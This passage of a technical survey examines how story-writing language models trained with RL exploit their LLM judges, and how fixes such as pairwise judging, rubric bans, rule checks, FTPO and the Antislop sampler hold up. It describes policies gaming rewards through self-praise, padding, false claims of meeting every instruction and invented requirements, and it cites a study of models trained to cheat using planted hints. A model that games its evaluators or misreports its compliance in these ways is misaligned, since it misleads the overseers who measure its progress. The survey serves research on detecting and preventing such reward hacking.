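Judges from different companies may have learned from the same books and websites, from raters with similar tastes or from one another's answers. They may also share a base model. Two of the four judges in Feuer and colleagues' study, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, are Qwen models, although DeepSeek fine-tuned the second on answers from its larger R1. The study found that all four judges, including the two from OpenAI, combined the criteria in very similar ways.

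A trick that works on one judge can also work on another, as the invented refusals did on GPT-4.1. A developer can test a proposed panel by having it score drafts with and without a habit the policy is known to have learned. A judge that rewards the habit is no use for measuring that policy's progress, whichever company made the judge.

### When human evaluation is independent

Human raters don't share a language model's training, but their ratings can still depend on the reward. Raters who follow the training judge's rubric will miss whatever it leaves out. Raters recruited online may paste the stories into a chatbot, much as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected when they tried to collect human answers. The developer would then be paying for ratings from an unknown model.

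People who read quickly may reward the same surface features as the judge. Surge AI describes stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth but later falls out of a chair. The company says casual readers miss such errors and reward impressive-looking prose, so its leaderboard uses expert writers who take more time.

A developer can check a panel of judges by showing the same pairs of stories, one written before training and one after, to both the panel and blind readers who haven't seen the rubric. If the readers see much less improvement than the panel's scores show, the developer shouldn't trust those scores or any leaderboard that uses similar judges.

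## Which changes to the reward make judges harder to exploit?

An independent evaluator can reveal that part of a gain is false, but the policy will keep exploiting the training judge until someone changes the reward. Researchers have tried comparing drafts instead of scoring them, banning known tricks, adding checks that don't depend on taste, changing the criteria partway through training, and bringing human writing into the process. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from other language models, and the human comparisons are small.

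### Comparing drafts with one another

*Writing-Zero* rewards a draft based on how it compares with another draft for the same prompt. The algorithm generates a group of drafts and picks one at random as a temporary reference. The judge compares each of the others with it, writing criteria and a critique and then scoring both drafts from 0 to 10. A draft that outscores the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other draft gets −1. Jia and colleagues use these numbers directly, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation.

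Suppose the judge would rank four drafts A, B, C and D, from best to worst. The rewards depend on which draft becomes the reference:

| Reference | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | – | −1 | −1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | – | −1 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | – |
| Average | +1 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |

On average the rewards follow the ranking, but a single draw of the reference can be uninformative. If A is the reference, good and bad drafts get the same reward of −1. Jia and colleagues therefore discard any group in which too many drafts get the same verdict, which for a group of 16 means 13 or more.

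Comparing drafts with each other doesn't by itself remove a judge's bias. A judge that favours self-praise even slightly will still prefer a story that praises itself to equally good stories that don't. Length is a particular risk because a draft can always be longer than the ones it is compared with.

The pairwise judge was also less accurate than the scalar model on creative writing pairs (57.5% against 64.7%), yet it trained the better policy. A formula from Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, helps to explain how that can happen. If a judge chooses between two of a policy's drafts, the expected gain over taking one at random is

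$$\text{Gap} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\Delta|\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

where Δ is the difference in true quality between the drafts and *q* is the probability that the judge picks the better one. They prove that, in an idealised version of training, a small update improves the writing in proportion to this gap. If the drafts differ by 2 points, a judge that is right 57.5% of the time gains 0.15 points, and one that is right 64.7% of the time gains 0.29. But if the policy learns a trick that lowers the second judge's accuracy to 45%, its gap becomes −0.1, and further training makes the stories worse.

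The human evidence that pairwise judging works better than scalar judging is weaker than the evidence that training helped at all. In both comparisons, the trained versions started from the supervised model. People preferred the pairwise-trained version to the supervised model on 47 of 166 requests, preferred the supervised model on 13, and saw no clear difference on 106. They preferred the pairwise-trained version to the scalar-trained version by only 28 to 18, and 46 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time.

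Motwani and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, keeping the same judge and rubric and changing only the form of the reward. They tested the policies on FictionBench, a set of story prompts on which GPT-5.2 picks the winner. Policies trained on absolute scores beat the untrained model in 57.5% of comparisons, while those trained on pairwise verdicts beat it in 69.6%. This is good evidence that pairwise comparison helps, at least when GPT-5.2 evaluates the results. But pairwise judges can still be exploited. One Llama policy trained with a pairwise judge won nearly all its creative writing comparisons by inventing requirements for its answers to meet.

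The computation needed depends on how many pairs of drafts the judge compares. *Writing-Zero* needs about one comparison per draft, while comparing every pair in a group of 16 drafts takes 120. Training the judge also took a lot of computation. Jia and colleagues had to stop training early because their procedure was discarding more than 95% of the examples as too easy or too hard, and they think a longer run would have produced a better judge.

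### Banning known tricks

Developers can also list known exploits as faults in the rubric. Under two such rules in Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model, an answer may not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it may not explain why it is good. The report warns that its rules may also favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, also from 2025, describes a rubric written after its developers examined the output of early, smaller runs. They found answers that flattered the user or praised themselves, and they penalised both in later runs. Mahmoud and colleagues mention that *AdvancedIF*, whose policy had claimed to follow every instruction, likewise added criteria against such tricks.

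A stricter judge can withhold credit from self-praise. When Wang and colleagues regraded the answers in *OPD Before RL*, they numbered the lines of each answer and made the judge quote the lines that met each criterion. A claim to have derived a formula then earned nothing without the derivation. However, they didn't train a policy against the stricter judge. Requiring quotes would also work less well for fiction, where the easiest sentence to quote is one that names the theme.

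Rules that ban specific tricks lag behind the policy because someone has to see a trick before banning it. By then, training has already reinforced the trick, and the ban increases the incentive to use the closest variant it doesn't cover. A ban on telling the user that a story is moving wouldn't obviously cover a character who hears a tale by the fire and thinks it is the truest thing anyone has ever said. A rule broad enough to cover that character would also penalise novels whose narrators comment on their own storytelling.

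*POLARIS* shows the same sequence in a real project. Policies trained on its rubric's positive criteria wrote purple prose, so the developers added a penalty for overwrought language. Readers of the final model's stories still complained that the language was too heavy.

Two recent projects try to shorten the delay. *CARE* (2026) looks for answers that score about as well as a trusted answer but are much worse, then updates the rubric while training continues. It rewrites criteria that have loopholes and adds new ones for tricks that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Early repair should prevent some wasted training, but it can't cover every trick a policy will find over hundreds of steps.

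### Combining taste with checks

Some creative writing requests include requirements that can be checked without taste, such as a word limit or a required opening line, and a reward model for prose may ignore them. *RLMR*, from Tencent and two Chinese universities, gives the example of a request for an extreme sports equipment slogan that starts with X and has at most 15 words. The reward model gave 9.0 to a slogan that broke these rules and 8.9 to one that followed them.

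The obvious remedy is to average the prose score with a pass or fail for the requirements. *RLMR* objects that no fixed weight suits every group. If most drafts break a rule, a well-written offender can still score above the average, and GRPO will reinforce it. The method instead calculates a penalty for each group, just large enough to put every offender below the mean:

$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max}^{\text{vio}} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

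Here *n* is the number of drafts, *k* is the number that break a rule, $r_{\max}^{\text{vio}}$ is the highest score among those *k* drafts, and γ is how far below the new mean that score should end up.

Suppose three drafts score 8, 8 and 3, and the second is too long. With γ set to 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2, or 4.

| Draft | Follows the rules | Prose score | Advantage before | Adjusted score | Advantage after |
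|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 8 | +0.71 | 8 | +1.39 |
| 2 | No | 8 | +0.71 | 4 | −0.46 |
| 3 | Yes | 3 | −1.41 | 3 | −0.93 |

The weak third draft still gets a negative advantage, so obeying the rules isn't enough to earn reinforcement.

The table shows results for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Claude models graded the two writing tests. The WriteEval score is the share of comparisons the Qwen model won against the best of six strong models' answers. The last two columns measure instruction following.

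| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Prose only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Rules only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Fixed average | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

(The 7.05 comes from the conference version, while the text of the preprint gives 6.35.) Training on rules alone made the writing worse. The full method also replaces groups of drafts that carry little information. Without that step, it scored 7.34 on WritingBench, so the penalty may account for only 0.2 points of its lead over the fixed average.

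In a human evaluation of 200 samples, *RLMR* won 45.5% of comparisons against the prose-only policy and 33.5% against the fixed average. The abstract reports a win rate of 72.75%, which equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%. That calculation is fair only if all the remaining comparisons were ties.

One example from the *RLMR* preprint shows a weakness of each reward. The prompt asks for a doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter, with required first and last sentences. The prose-only policy wrote a warm reply but left out the required opening. The policy trained on the fixed average included both sentences but wrote stock phrases between them.

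This method needs a second model to write a checklist for each request and check drafts against it, and that model can also make mistakes. Among the drafts that pass, the reward still depends only on the prose score. A story of the right length with a lighthouse, a character named Elias and a closing compliment passes unless the user has forbidden them.

### Changing the criteria during training

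A fixed rubric gives the policy hundreds of steps to learn the rubric's weak points. To counter this, Yang and colleagues leave out a random selection of criteria at every step, so that a trick aimed at one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. Motwani and colleagues add criteria one at a time. For the first 100 steps they train only on whether a story fits the prompt, then they add plot coherence, then character, and so on through 13 criteria, ending with originality. Each new criterion gets half the weight and the older ones split the rest equally, so with all 13 in use, each older criterion has a weight of 1/24.

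The interval of 100 steps came from a test in which Motwani and colleagues trained policies on single criteria for 200 steps. The test showed overoptimisation in fiction quite directly, because the stories kept improving on the criterion used for training, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

The judge is a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, Qwen3-4B, so the method needs no stronger model and no human labels. It compares every pair of drafts on every active criterion. Eight drafts make 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 verdicts per prompt. Runs took one to three days.

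Three professionals with creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote each story. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons, and they didn't systematically favour longer stories. This is one of the better human evaluations of a story-writing policy, and it shows that training improved the stories.

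It doesn't show that changing the criteria was the reason, because the professionals compared the policy only with the untrained model. The evidence on that point comes from GPT-5.2, which gave these win rates against the untrained model:

| Rubric | Reward | FictionBench | EQ-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria from the start | Absolute | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Random criteria left out | Absolute | 65.7% | 55.4% |
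| All criteria from the start | Pairwise | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Criteria added gradually | Absolute | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Criteria added gradually | Pairwise | 73.9% | 69.3% |

By these figures, most of the improvement came from pairwise judging, and the gradual rubric added 4.3 points on one test and 1.1 on the other. The gradual rubric's effect looks much larger in Elo ratings on the EQ-Bench prompts, which rose from 1,195 to 1,577. On a third benchmark, the pairwise policy that had all the criteria from the start did slightly better. The order of the criteria seems not to matter on FictionBench, where three random orders did at least as well as the planned one. On the EQ-Bench prompts, the same three orders had win rates from 51.4% to 72.1%, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

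Two other results favour the full method more clearly. The policy trained on absolute scores from a fixed rubric repeated phrases more than the untrained model did, and sometimes put stray symbols mid-sentence. The policy with the gradual rubric repeated itself less than the untrained model, and its word choices stayed nearly as varied as before training. Adding a KL penalty reduced its FictionBench win rate to 50.5%, so a penalty strong enough to keep the policy near its starting point also removed the benefit of training.

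Adding criteria leaves the same judge in place. If Qwen3-4B scores lush description higher whatever the question, the policy can use it to raise its score on all 13 criteria. Two of the criteria reward sensory detail, and none explicitly penalises too many metaphors.

### Putting human stories into the group

The developers of *POLARIS* worried that their model's drafts would come to score so alike that GRPO would have little to learn from. For each prompt, the policy writes five drafts, and the developers add a published human story as a sixth member of the group. The judge scores all six. The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the five drafts alone, and the human story's advantage is

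$$A^* = \alpha\,\frac{r^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *r*\* is its score and α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. If the drafts average 50 with a standard deviation of 10 and the human story gets 70, its advantage is 0.8. The update then makes the human story's words more probable, much as it would for a good draft.

This protection is limited because the same judge also scores the human story. If a trick lifted the average score of the policy's drafts to 80, with the same standard deviation, the human story would get −0.4, and training would push the policy away from human writing. That probably didn't happen here, because GPT-5.4 still rated the human stories well above the final model's.

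Training used 1,388 stories from 100 purchased anthologies and cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge, Gemini 3 Flash. Two annotators read outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The trained model won 67.5% of comparisons with its starting model, with ties counted as half a win and a 95% interval from 55% to 80%. It was roughly even with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size, winning 51.2%.

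The training judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the model more favorably. In pairwise comparisons on EQ-Bench's creative prompts, it ranked the model third of 14, four places above Qwen3.5-27B and two above Gemini 3 Flash itself. *POLARIS* treats the judge's lower ranking of its own writing as evidence against self-preference, but that result would also be expected if the policy had learned during training to write what this judge scores highly.

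No human readers compared the model with a matched version trained without human stories. On the project's own rubric, GPT-5.4 gave the model 52.1 and the matched version 49.7. For stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words, the scores were 44.1 and 37.7. Each figure comes from a single training run. On these scores, most of the improvement over the starting model's 18.5 came from ordinary GRPO with a detailed rubric, and the human stories seem to have helped mainly with very long stories. Simply training the model to copy the same human stories made it far worse than the starting model, with a score of −60.6.

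The annotators praised the model's voice and its attention to the prompt. They also found confusing transitions, contradictory details and too much jargon. One wrote that many of the puns in a story about a shy synthesizer enthusiast in Osaka felt "try hard".

### Learning from professional edits

A reward model can also learn what professionals would change. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on 1,282 paragraphs written by language models, each paired with an expert's edited version. The two versions have nearly the same content, so the difference between them points to the faults the expert removed, such as clichés and needless explanation. This is harder to isolate in ordinary preference pairs, which often differ in many ways at once. Their best model, a small one that only outputs scores, matched 74% of the judgements in their benchmark.

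Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the reward model only for choosing between drafts, not for training a policy. For each of 100 passages, a model produced 20 edited versions, and nine professional writers ranked the one the reward model scored highest against a randomly chosen edit and the original. The top-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original. Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time. An individual writer agreed about 55% of the time when two scores were within half a point and 80% when they were more than three points apart.

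Picking the best of 20 puts far less pressure on a reward model than training does. On one set of benchmark pairs, each containing a human text and a machine text, the reward model was right almost every time, but so was Pangram, which only detects machine writing. On pairs of human texts, the reward model's accuracy fell to 67.3%. It may partly be recognising machine prose, in which case a policy could raise its reward by hiding the usual signs of machine writing without telling a better story. The reward model also learned from single paragraphs, so it has no basis for judging a story's ending.

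### Controlling length

Length was the first of these exploits to get its own fix. The simplest fix subtracts a small amount from the reward for every token. At 0.002 points per token, the penalty for 300 tokens of padding is 0.6 points, so the padding lowers the total reward if the judge's bonus for it is 0.5. The same penalty applies to the added tokens when a story needs another scene.

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried such penalties on general requests, along with stronger KL penalties and limits on the maximum reward. All of them helped in some settings but needed careful tuning, and a KL penalty strong enough to hold length down also made the answers worse. Their own method gives the reward model two outputs that together predict which answer people preferred. Training pushes one output to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. They then discard the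 length output and train the policy on the other.

*ODIN* removes a statistical link between reward and length. In comparisons at equal answer lengths, judged mainly by models, its policies scored higher than policies trained with ordinary reward models and penalties. But even with this method, a policy could still earn credit for a short paragraph explaining how well its poem meets the request.

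Story prompts usually request a length, which gives developers a more objective check. In the *RLMR* experiments, the prose-only policy grew to more than 1,400 tokens per answer, while the policy with the rule check kept its answer length under control. *POLARIS* had the opposite problem. Its rubric had so many penalties that a very short story could score well because it had fewer sentences to fault. The developers therefore scaled the reward by the square root of the length ratio, so a story at a quarter of the requested length keeps half its reward. A heavier length penalty had often destabilised training.

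### What each method leaves open

| Method | Problem it addresses | Main evidence | What a policy can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging (Jia and colleagues) | Inflated scores and over-explanation | People: 28 wins, 18 losses and 120 ties against scalar training | Any feature the judge prefers when it sees two drafts together |
| Bans on praise and self-justification | Claims about the answer's own quality | Regrading removed the credit for such claims, on science questions | Variants that the rule doesn't name |
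| Mixed rewards (*RLMR*) | Good prose that ignores the request | People: 45.5% wins over a prose-only reward | Stock habits in drafts that follow the rules; the checker's mistakes |
| Gradual rubric (Motwani and colleagues) | Overoptimising one criterion | Three professionals: 70.5% over the untrained model | Biases that affect the judge's verdict on every criterion |
| Human stories in the group (*POLARIS*) | Drafts that score too much alike | Two annotators: 67.5% over the starting model | Heavy prose and contradictions that the judge tolerates |
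| Rewards from edits (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Clichés and other faults that experts remove | Nine writers: 66% agreement, with no policy trained | Signs of machine writing that can be hidden; faults of plot |
| Length control (Chen and colleagues) | Padding | Mainly model judges, on general requests | Short passages of self-praise or explanation |

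## Can stock phrases be removed once a model has learned them?

A better reward affects only future training. If a finished model already overuses phrases such as "voice barely above a whisper", its developer can list them and block them while the model writes, or train the model again to avoid them. Either method can remove most uses of the listed phrases, but others may take their place.

### Why simple bans work poorly

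Models write in tokens, which are often only pieces of words. The crudest way to ban a phrase is to make one of its tokens so unlikely that the model never picks it. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as "cat" plus "atonic". Banning the "cat" token also removes the word "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. When they banned 8,000 patterns this way, gemma-3-12b's writing quality score fell from 68 to 28 out of 100, and its text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

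Asking the model to avoid a word is gentler but less reliable. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave a small Qwen model 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the obvious answer. The model gave the forbidden answer 5% of the time when its chance of doing so without the instruction was below 20%, and 44% of the time when that chance was at least 80%. This is a problem for removing stock phrases, because the instruction failed most often on the words the model was most likely to use. Naming the word can also backfire, since it raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. In most failures, though, the instruction was just too weak. A story gives a model many more ways to avoid a word than a one-word answer does, so these rates probably don't carry over to fiction.

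An instruction that removes a phrase may still leave some of its meaning in the text. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that when models were instructed to avoid a concept, the forbidden words disappeared, but the text still moved slightly closer to the concept in meaning.

General advice to avoid clichés did worse than a list of specific words. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told 20 models to avoid clichéd character names, names became more repetitive in 13 of them, although the average change was small enough that it could be due to chance. In one case, an anti-cliché prompt raised the share of stories that opened with the same four words from 32.5% to 53.8%. Those percentages would match 26 and 43 stories out of 80, the usual number of English stories per run, so this may be one small sample picked from many. It still shows that a developer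 can't assume such a prompt will help.

### Going back to the first token

Paech and colleagues built the Antislop sampler, which acts only after a complete banned phrase has appeared. It returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again from the plausible alternatives. Because the sampler waits for the whole phrase, a developer can ban "catatonic" without also banning "cat". It can also ban general patterns, and it removed every "not X, but Y" construction it was set to detect.

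The new probability of the first token is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

where *s* is the ban strength, from 0 (no ban) to 1 (in effect a total ban). Intermediate values let a phrase through when nothing else fits. In Paech and colleagues' example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model begins "The art of Tapestry". "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99, and the runner-up, "Mural", had 0.0005. A ban strength of 0.2 cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099. The sampler discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the leader, and "Mural" is only a twentieth as likely, so "Tapestry" stays. The sampler then ignores the word at that position to avoid an endless loop.

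With a ban strength of 0.4, the probability of "Tapestry" would fall to 0.000099. If those were the only two candidates, the sampler would choose "Mural" about five times in six, and the essay would go off topic. Still, 0.4 worked well in a broader test, where it removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt required them.

At full strength, the sampler removed every listed pattern, and a model judge scored the writing slightly above the original. But the sampler slows output, because the model has to rewrite text each time it goes back. Output slowed by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases, since few users would need such long lists.

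The sampler also leaves the model unchanged. *Artificial Epanorthosis* describes the overuse of "not X, but Y" as a habit learned in training rather than a fault in how models pick tokens. If so, the habit returns when someone runs the model without the sampler.

### Training the model to choose another token

Final token preference optimization (FTPO) trains the model to avoid banned phrases, using examples collected by the sampler. Each time the sampler backtracks from a banned phrase, it records the text so far, the token that began the phrase and the plausible alternatives. In one example, a user has asked for a story, and the model has written "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

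FTPO works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each chosen token *c*, let $\Delta_c$ be its logit minus the rejected token's. The preference loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\left(1 + e^{m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{m - \Delta_c}{m},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

Here *m* is the margin by which a chosen token should win, and "clamp" keeps the weight between 0 and 1. The default margin is 2, which makes the chosen token about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. If "Elara" has a logit of 5 partway through training, the calculation might look like this:

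| Chosen name | Logit | Lead over "Elara" | Weight | Loss before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madelyne | 2 | −3 | 1 | 5.01 |
| Freya | 4 | −1 | 1 | 3.05 |
| Nadia | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.31 |
| Isolde | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.69 |

The weighted average is 3.48. Training now mainly raises "Madelyne" and "Freya", and no longer raises "Isolde", which has reached the margin. Without this limit, "Isolde" could keep rising until it replaced "Elara" as the stock name.

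Two further terms limit side effects. The first lets the logits of the five names change without penalty within a small window around their original values; beyond that window, the penalty grows with the square of the excess. The second penalises any change in the logits of all other tokens in the vocabulary. Learning to avoid "Elara" should therefore have little effect on how likely the model is to write "the" or "castle" at that point.

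In a test with default settings, rejected logits fell by an average of 3.93, chosen logits rose by 1.23 and the rest fell by 0.26. Removing one safeguard, the penalty on the target tokens, cut the writing score from 68 to 40. Weakening another by raising the margin to 16, so that training almost never stopped pushing the logits apart, cut the score to 20 and reduced the output to single repeated words.

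### How well does it work?

Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected text. Both methods used the same examples, but DPO trained the model on only one alternative from each.

| gemma-3-12b | Patterns on the list | Banned uses removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Vocabulary diversity |
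|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed more of the listed phrases than DPO and did much less damage. Part of DPO's damage came from its settings. In a separate test with 1,000 banned patterns, a stronger restraint kept DPO's quality loss below 1%, but DPO then removed only 75% of banned uses, compared with FTPO's 94%. FTPO removed only 66% on Llama-3.3-70B, where the researchers had to restrict training to the output layer to avoid damage.

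GPT-5 scored the quality of the shorter pieces, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long stories. GPT-5's rubric focused on errors, coherence and repetition, so the scores are reasonable evidence that FTPO didn't break the model, but weaker evidence that the stories read well. If training had replaced familiar phrases with nonsensical ones, a GPT judge might not have lowered its scores, given how highly GPT models rated Heilig's nonsense. Paech and colleagues leave a test with human readers to future work.

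### Do new habits replace the old ones?

The suppression figures count only listed patterns, so they would miss any new stock phrases that replaced them. Paech and colleagues have some evidence against wholesale replacement, since the slop fingerprint of their retrained gemma-3-12b was closer to those of human authors than any other model's was. Their software can also run extra rounds to find phrases that emerge after the first ban, but the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list allow no additions after the first round.

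Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured replacement directly, using character names. Their Slop Ratio is the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name:

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i (c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

*N* is the number of named characters, and $c_i$ is how many of them have name *i*. If ten characters include four Elaras, two Hemlocks and four people with unique names, the ratio is (12 + 2) / 90, or 15.6%. The researchers then split this ratio between known names, which each made up at least 2% of the characters in the model's ordinary stories, and emergent names, which did not. If only Elara was known, known names would contribute 13.3 percentage points and emergent names 2.2.

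They compared several remedies, including a list of each model's 20 most common names with an instruction not to use them. Their own remedy, speculative naming, gives the process a memory:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders for the characters' names.
2. It proposes five sets of names and states how probable each set is.
3. A program looks up how common each name was in the model's ordinary stories and how common it has been in the current run, and takes the higher figure.
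4. The strict version picks the most probable set in which every name is below 2%. If there is none, it picks the set with the lowest total.
5. The program fills in the names and updates its count.

A softer version multiplies each set's stated probability by $e^{-\lambda s}$, where *s* is the set's total frequency and λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 10, an unused set with a probability of 0.4 would be chosen about four times in five over a set with a probability of 0.6 and a name used for 18% of characters.

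| Method | Shared names, known | Shared names, emergent | English names in a civil register |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.2% | 52% |
| List of 20 banned names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Speculative naming, strict | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

On average, the banned list removed 6.8 percentage points of old repetition and added 1.2 points of new, so less than a fifth came back. New names did replace old ones. Gemma 3 27B had used "Tiber" 68 times in about 200 stories, and with the list it used "Hemlock" 44 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect and conclude that such lists merely displace repetition, which is a stronger claim than their averages support. The bigger problem was that models turned to invented names. In one case the list caused more repetition than it removed. Llama 3.3 70B seldom named its characters without the list, but with it used "Zorvath" 78 times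 and "Zephyrine" 73 times.

Speculative naming works without access to a model's weights or token probabilities, but uses about 3.3 times as many tokens. Most of its benefit came from asking for several sets of names, which cut repetition by 89% even without the memory. The memory still helped with persistent names. Without it, "Elara" remained the most common name throughout a run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B. The headline result, a 0.4% chance of a match, overstates the variety of names because it counts "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" as different. For first names alone, the chance was 1.0%.

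Three people, including the study's first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the names from strict speculative naming more natural than the ordinary ones in six pairs and less natural in two, with four ties, a difference that could easily be chance. A reader comparing two stories also can't tell that a name recurs across two hundred.

The study included an FTPO version of Gemma 3 27B, so it is an outside test of the method. The retrained model's Slop Ratio was 4.4%, about half the original's 9.1%, but "Tiber" was still its most common name. When the researchers also banned its 20 most common names, it used "Fitzwilliam" 51 times. Retraining halved the repetition of English story openings but had no effect on the most common Spanish opening.

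Changing names doesn't appear to make plots more varied either. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues left out the pictures or words that each story normally had to include, the stories became more alike, whatever the characters were called.

### What happens when training resumes

FTPO changes which token the model prefers but not how the judge scores, so further reinforcement learning can bring a suppressed phrase back if the judge still rewards it. Nobody has tested this with stock phrases, but two other pieces of work suggest what to expect.

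He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, taught models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints, then trained the habit away. Supervised training on honest answers cut GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate from 70.3% to 5.9% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Later training on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating raised the rate to 11.1%. When GRPO was used to suppress the cheating instead, the same later training raised the rate from 6.6% to 12.4%. Both rates were still below the model's 26.1% before it was taught to cheat, and on the smaller Qwen3-4B the supervised fix barely weakened. Training on cheating itself did more to undo the suppression, with 2,000 examples bringing GPT-OSS-20B's rate back up to 35.5%.

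A judge that favours a phrase would be closer to the second case, since it would keep rewarding the suppressed habit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models behaviours during GRPO with an equation from population genetics, which can be used to estimate how fast such a habit would grow. In this equation, a habit's log-odds grow in proportion to its reward advantage and to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers with the habit. This last factor, which also appeared in the push towards lighthouses, is small for rare habits. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 10% of stories and FTPO cuts that to 1%. If the reward advantage stays positive and constant, the equation implies that the phrase will return to 10%, but that this will take about seven times as long as going from 10% to 50%. Suppression would therefore delay the phrase's return, and the delay would be longer if the phrase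 were made rarer.

How much that matters may depend on the order of training. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, describes using FTPO after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning to reduce endless repetition of the same text, which fell from 13.8% of responses to 1.2%. The reinforcement learning that followed rewarded correct answers to checkable tasks. A model stuck in a loop never reaches an answer, so this reward did not reinforce loops. A story judge that favours "voice barely above a whisper" would help bring the phrase back. The developer of a writing model would do better to apply FTPO after reinforcement learning, and to filter the phrase out of the next model's training data, as OpenAI did with goblins.
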